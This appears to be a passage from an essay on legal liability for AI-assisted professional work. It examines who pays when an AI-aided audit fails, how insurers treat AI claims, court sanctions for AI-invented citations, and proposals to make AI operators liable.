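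Accountants who avoid AI may also run a legal risk. *The future is now* (September 2025), from the law firm DWF, took the view that professionals were not yet negligent for doing without it. Ten months later, the UKJT wrote that a professional could be negligent for not using AI if a competent colleague would have used it. One of its examples, listed in Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, is an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud in a business with too many similar transactions for people to check one by one. The statement does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

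In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for losing barges in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device. Courts usually give professionals more protection by letting the profession's own customs set the standard. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, a McGill Law Journal article, discusses the criticism that this discourages innovation, because professionals who depart from custom take a greater legal risk.

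For now, a claim against an accountant for failing to use AI would be hard to win. The bank would need evidence that a particular tool would probably have found the false sales. The FRC's review of the largest British firms suggests that few firms have such evidence. A roll-up that published good error figures would help its own defence and make it easier to sue accountants who don't use such tools.

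### The possible defendants

| Defendant | Legal theory | Main obstacle | Likely source of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner who signed | Her own negligence | Limits on who may sue an auditor | The audit firm's insurer, then her savings |
| Audit firm | Liability for its partners and staff | The same limits, and few assets | Its insurer |
| Services company | Careless choice, design or testing of the tool | It gave the bank no opinion | Its insurer or its own funds |
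| Investor | Directing the cuts that caused the failure | Shareholders' limited liability | The investor's insurer or fund |
| AI developer | Careless design, or breach of its contract with the services company | No dealings with the bank, and a contractual cap | Its insurer or its own funds |

A limited liability partnership generally protects accountants from claims over their colleagues' mistakes, but not over their own. The bank can therefore sue the partner personally. She probably doesn't have $4 million, so the firm's insurance matters more to the bank than her savings. She may also lose her licence.

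An audit firm is liable as an employer for what its employees do wrong in the course of their work and, if it is a partnership, for its partners. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that because AI is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for it. The firm is still liable for an employee who misuses AI.

Liability is harder to assign when staff are leased. If a junior on the services company's payroll gave the tool the wrong document, a court would ask who controlled her work. Auditing standards put the partner in charge of the whole team, so the audit firm would probably be liable for her mistake. According to Jones in *The risks and rewards of AI*, the FRC's guidance also leaves the audit firm and the partner fully responsible for the quality of the audit.

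The audit firm that signs may have little money, because it pays much of its revenue to the services company and owns no offices or software. Suppose it has $200,000 in cash and a $2 million insurance policy that also covers its legal costs. If those costs reach $500,000, the bank can collect at most $1.7 million, leaving it $2.3 million short. The bank could try to recover the fees that the audit firm paid to the services company, but this would be difficult if the firm received staff and software worth roughly what it paid.

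The services company chose the tool, configured it and decided how many people would check its output, so it may have had the best chance of preventing the loss. But many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a special relationship, and the services company never told the bank anything.

The audit firm has an easier route, because it has a contract with the services company. It could argue that the services company supplied a defective tool and should contribute to the damages. English law also allows a defendant to seek a contribution from others who are liable for the same damage. However, the contract may cap such claims, for example at one year's software fees. If those are $150,000, the audit firm can pass on only a small part of the loss. The contract may even require the audit firm to indemnify the services company for its losses.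 The investor's lawyers can negotiate these terms when they set up both companies, and the bank will probably never see them. A cap in the audit firm's contract with the distributor would not normally bind the bank, which didn't sign it.

**The investor.** Shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. A court may ignore the separation between a company and its owner if the owner has abused it, for instance by mixing their money, but a well-advised investor will avoid this. The bank would do better to argue that the investor directed the harmful decision. After a refinery fire killed two workers, the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007) that a parent company can be liable if it imposes a budget strategy on its subsidiary and directs how the strategy is carried out, disregarding the subsidiary's interests. Under that rule, an investor who only set an overall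 profit target would probably be safe, but one who ordered 20-minute reviews might not be. Courts could be slower to apply the rule to lost money than to deaths.

Investors have sometimes paid settlements over poor supervision at companies they owned. In 2021 the private equity firm H.I.G. agreed to pay almost $20 million to settle claims that South Bay, a chain of mental health clinics it had owned, billed Massachusetts's Medicaid programme for care by unlicensed and badly supervised staff. The claims relied on laws against defrauding the government, which a private lender can't use to recover its own losses.

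By the time the bank sues, the fund may also have sold the services company and paid out the proceeds. A careful buyer might look for possible claims and make the seller cover them, but a manager selling to its own fund has less reason to look. *Private Equity's Accountability Deficit* (Gordon and Lund, 2026) shows that private equity firms increasingly sell to one another or to funds they manage themselves. Of 1,619 sales and other exits in 2025, only 26 were stock market listings, and fewer than a third were sales to ordinary companies.

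**The AI developer.** The UKJT thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. It also expects most software to fall outside the British law that makes producers liable for defective goods without proof of negligence. A new European Union directive treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a bank. The services company could sue the developer under their contract, up to any liability cap it contains. Owning part of the group, as OpenAI does with Thrive Holdings, doesn't by itself make the developer liable.

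Tax work is simpler because it needs no separate audit firm, and the client can sue the company that holds the money and the software. But a client who paid $2,000 too much in tax will rarely hire a lawyer to recover it. If one software fault affected thousands of returns, the clients could try to sue together, unless their contracts require individual arbitration.

### What insurers will cover

Most of the bank's $1.7 million would come from the audit firm's insurer, so the policy's wording matters. A professional liability policy normally covers mistakes in professional services whatever tools the professional used, including AI unless the insurer excludes it.

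Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI. If the audit firm's policy had that exclusion, the bank could collect at most $200,000 from the firm. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so the exclusions matter less to accountants.

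Other insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy would suit the services company, which can measure how the tool performs. The audit firm would still need professional cover that doesn't exclude AI. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, expect underwriters to look closely at how professional firms govern and audit their AI.

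A policy without an exclusion can still leave claims unpaid. Professional policies usually cover only claims that arrive while they are in force, so a firm that closes needs to buy extra cover for later claims. Many also cap the total payout for a year. If the same software fault affected ten audits and the audit firm had one $2 million policy, ten lenders would have to share what remained after legal costs. Insurers have good reason to be wary of AI because one fault can lead to many claims.

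### Court sanctions for invented citations

No court appears to have decided a case like the bank's, but judges have dealt with many lawyers who filed AI-invented citations. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave perhaps the clearest account of what a signature means. In that case, a California immigration firm had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs. The managing lawyer, Mike Sethi, signed them, and his colleague William Rounds argued the case. They admitted that they did not normally check the citations, and two of the cases in the main brief did not exist.

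The firm prohibited AI and told the graduates to check their own work. The court held that this was no excuse, because lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a brief, not when they research or draft it. It fined both lawyers and suspended them from practising before it for six months, largely because they had given false explanations. Their clients had won the appeal. A professional can therefore face discipline for careless review even when the client suffers no loss, whereas a negligence claim requires one.

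The source of an error makes little difference to who is liable. In March 2026, another federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' fees over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced them.

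English courts have put more emphasis on supervision. In the leading case, *Ayinde* (2025), the court raised concerns about training and supervision as well as the conduct of individual lawyers (Local Government Lawyer, *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*). In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal went further and held that a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses their own. Lawyers who bring certain immigration cases there must now sign a statement that each authority they cite exists, can be found using the citation given, and supports their point. An auditor could sign a similar statement about the evidence behind each conclusion, which would be harder to sign without checking the evidence than a general opinion.

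Some judges have reached people who did not sign, and firms themselves:

- In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the judge sanctioned a supervising lawyer whose colleague had signed the brief. He had also ignored the court's orders to explain himself.
- A New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, although he admitted breaking the firm's policy on checking AI output (Loudon (2026), in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*).
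- An English judge called two fake citations "in substance a failure of management" and made the firm, Gordon & Thompson, pay the wasted costs. He declined to refer the solicitor to the regulator himself, according to Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*.
- In California, a firm that had not checked a contract attorney's work appealed against $6,000 in sanctions and lost, as a blog post on *Quinteros v. Harbor Dist. Co* (2026) describes.

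These fines are small compared with the cost of checking. If a proper check costs a firm $900 per brief, skipping it saves money unless at least about one unchecked brief in 12 leads to a fine of $10,500, the total in New York. A suspension or public embarrassment does far more damage than a fine, and probably does more to deter lawyers.

The comparison with accounting is also limited because lawyers owe special duties to the court and a judge can look up a citation in minutes. False citations still often go unnoticed. Government lawyers did not point out the invented cases in *LNU*, and in another California case the court refused to award fees to opponents who hadn't noticed the fakes, according to ABA Journal. In accounting, no opposing party reads most tax returns or private audit files.

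### Whether the signer takes the blame for others

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system she barely controls goes wrong, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. The audit partner fits this description fairly well. Her name is on the opinion, although she didn't choose the tool, hire the staff or approve the final budget.

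English law may even give the tool's owner a reason to keep a human signer. According to lawyers at Pinsent Masons, the UKJT linked liability to autonomy, so a developer is more likely to be liable for what a system does without human input. A human signer makes the system look less autonomous. She may therefore protect its owner from liability even if she catches few of its errors.

The sanctions cases support this criticism less than they seem to. Most of the lawyers could have found the false citations in minutes, and Sethi managed the firm whose procedures failed. Judges also give some weight to how much control a lawyer had. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation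 Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. An audit partner who has too few staff all year has a better case for leniency than a lawyer who skipped a simple check.

The term also describes who gets blamed better than who loses money. In the example, the partner may lose her career, but the bank bears $2.3 million of the loss, more than half. The services company and the investor pay nothing unless the bank or the audit firm can overcome the obstacles to suing them.

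Defenders of personal liability reply that a reviewer with nothing at stake would soon approve anything. Liability also gives her an argument against the budget board, since a partner who could lose her licence has good reason to refuse to sign. Some evidence suggests that personal accountability helps. Carcello and Li (2013) found that audit quality improved and fees rose after Britain began requiring audit partners to sign in their own names in 2009. But Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear improvement when American audit firms had to start naming the responsible partner in 2017. Both studies examined public identification rather than legal liability, and both predate AI drafting.

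The defenders are right that the signer should remain liable for what she can control, such as noticing that the tool used the wrong document. But threatening her with a larger penalty won't give her more staff or a better tool. The founder of BF Borgers faced personal liability and still signed audits nobody had done, and ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors approved denials in seconds. Whoever decides how much time and information the signer has therefore needs to be liable too.

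### Proposals to hold organizations responsible

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would make the operators of some AI systems liable for bad professional advice. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, March 2026) reports that the bill would bar a company from letting its chatbot give substantive advice that only a licensed person may give. Users could sue for their actual losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not free the company from liability. Developers that only license the technology to others would not be liable.

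LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate amended the bill on May 26, 2026 and sent it to its Rules Committee on June 5. As of September, it listed no later action. The Assembly's version was awaiting a final vote. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the two-year session ends at the end of December, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would not help the bank, because its amended text defines a chatbot as a system that simulates conversation with users. The audit tool is an internal system whose results a licensed accountant signs. An AI roll-up could probably avoid the bill by putting a professional between the software and the client, even if that professional had only 20 seconds to review each file. The bill addresses advice that no licensed professional has reviewed, but it does not address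 weak review.

A broader proposal would cover both. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, published by CLEAR, an association of licensing bodies, summarises an opinion piece that would put duties on the organizations that develop and deploy AI for professional work. They would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits and any conflicts of interest, provide human oversight, keep records, and pay for foreseeable harm. This fits the audit example because the services company would have duties of its own. Courts or regulators would have to decide how accurate the AI must be, and whether a harm was foreseeable when the tool had passed its tests.

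For audits, a state could also make the services company jointly liable, which would let the bank collect the whole sum from either company, or it could require the audit firm to carry more insurance. The table shows the effect of each option in the example if the bank won its case against the audit firm, leaving aside the partner's savings.

| Arrangement | Bank recovers | Services company pays |
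|---|---|---|
| As described | $1.7 million | Nothing |
| As described, but the insurer excludes AI | At most $0.2 million | Nothing |
| Audit firm must have $5 million of cover that includes AI, with legal costs on top | $4 million | Nothing directly |
| Services company is jointly liable | $4 million | $2.3 million |

Joint liability does the most to change the services company's incentives, because the company that saves money by shortening reviews would pay when they fail. Its serious drawback is that a company liable for an audit will want more say in how the auditors do it, which the ownership and independence rules are meant to prevent. A state could reduce this conflict by limiting joint liability to failures in what the company supplies, such as a defective tool or too few staff. An owner could still leave the company with too few assets to pay claims, so the rule would work better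 with compulsory insurance.

England already requires solicitors' firms to carry at least £2 million or £3 million of insurance per claim, depending on how they are organized. Their regulator restricts what insurers may exclude and requires six years of cover after a firm closes. Most American states don't require lawyers to carry insurance. Compulsory insurance is the most reliable way to get the bank its money. But it improves review only if careless firms pay higher premiums, and insurers would need error rates or other good evidence to set those premiums.

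Review logs could supply some of that evidence. They could show, for example, that the partner spent 20 minutes on the sales and never opened a bank statement, or that she asked for more staff and the services company refused. Vos advises lawyers who use AI to keep a clear audit trail of their checks, according to Hughes-Williams and Brain. The judge in *Hill* requires lawyers in his court to keep records of how they used AI, such as their prompts. Logs would help a careful signer defend herself and make it easier to hold the services company liable for its share of the loss. The services company owns the software that records the logs, so the audit firm should keep its own copy.
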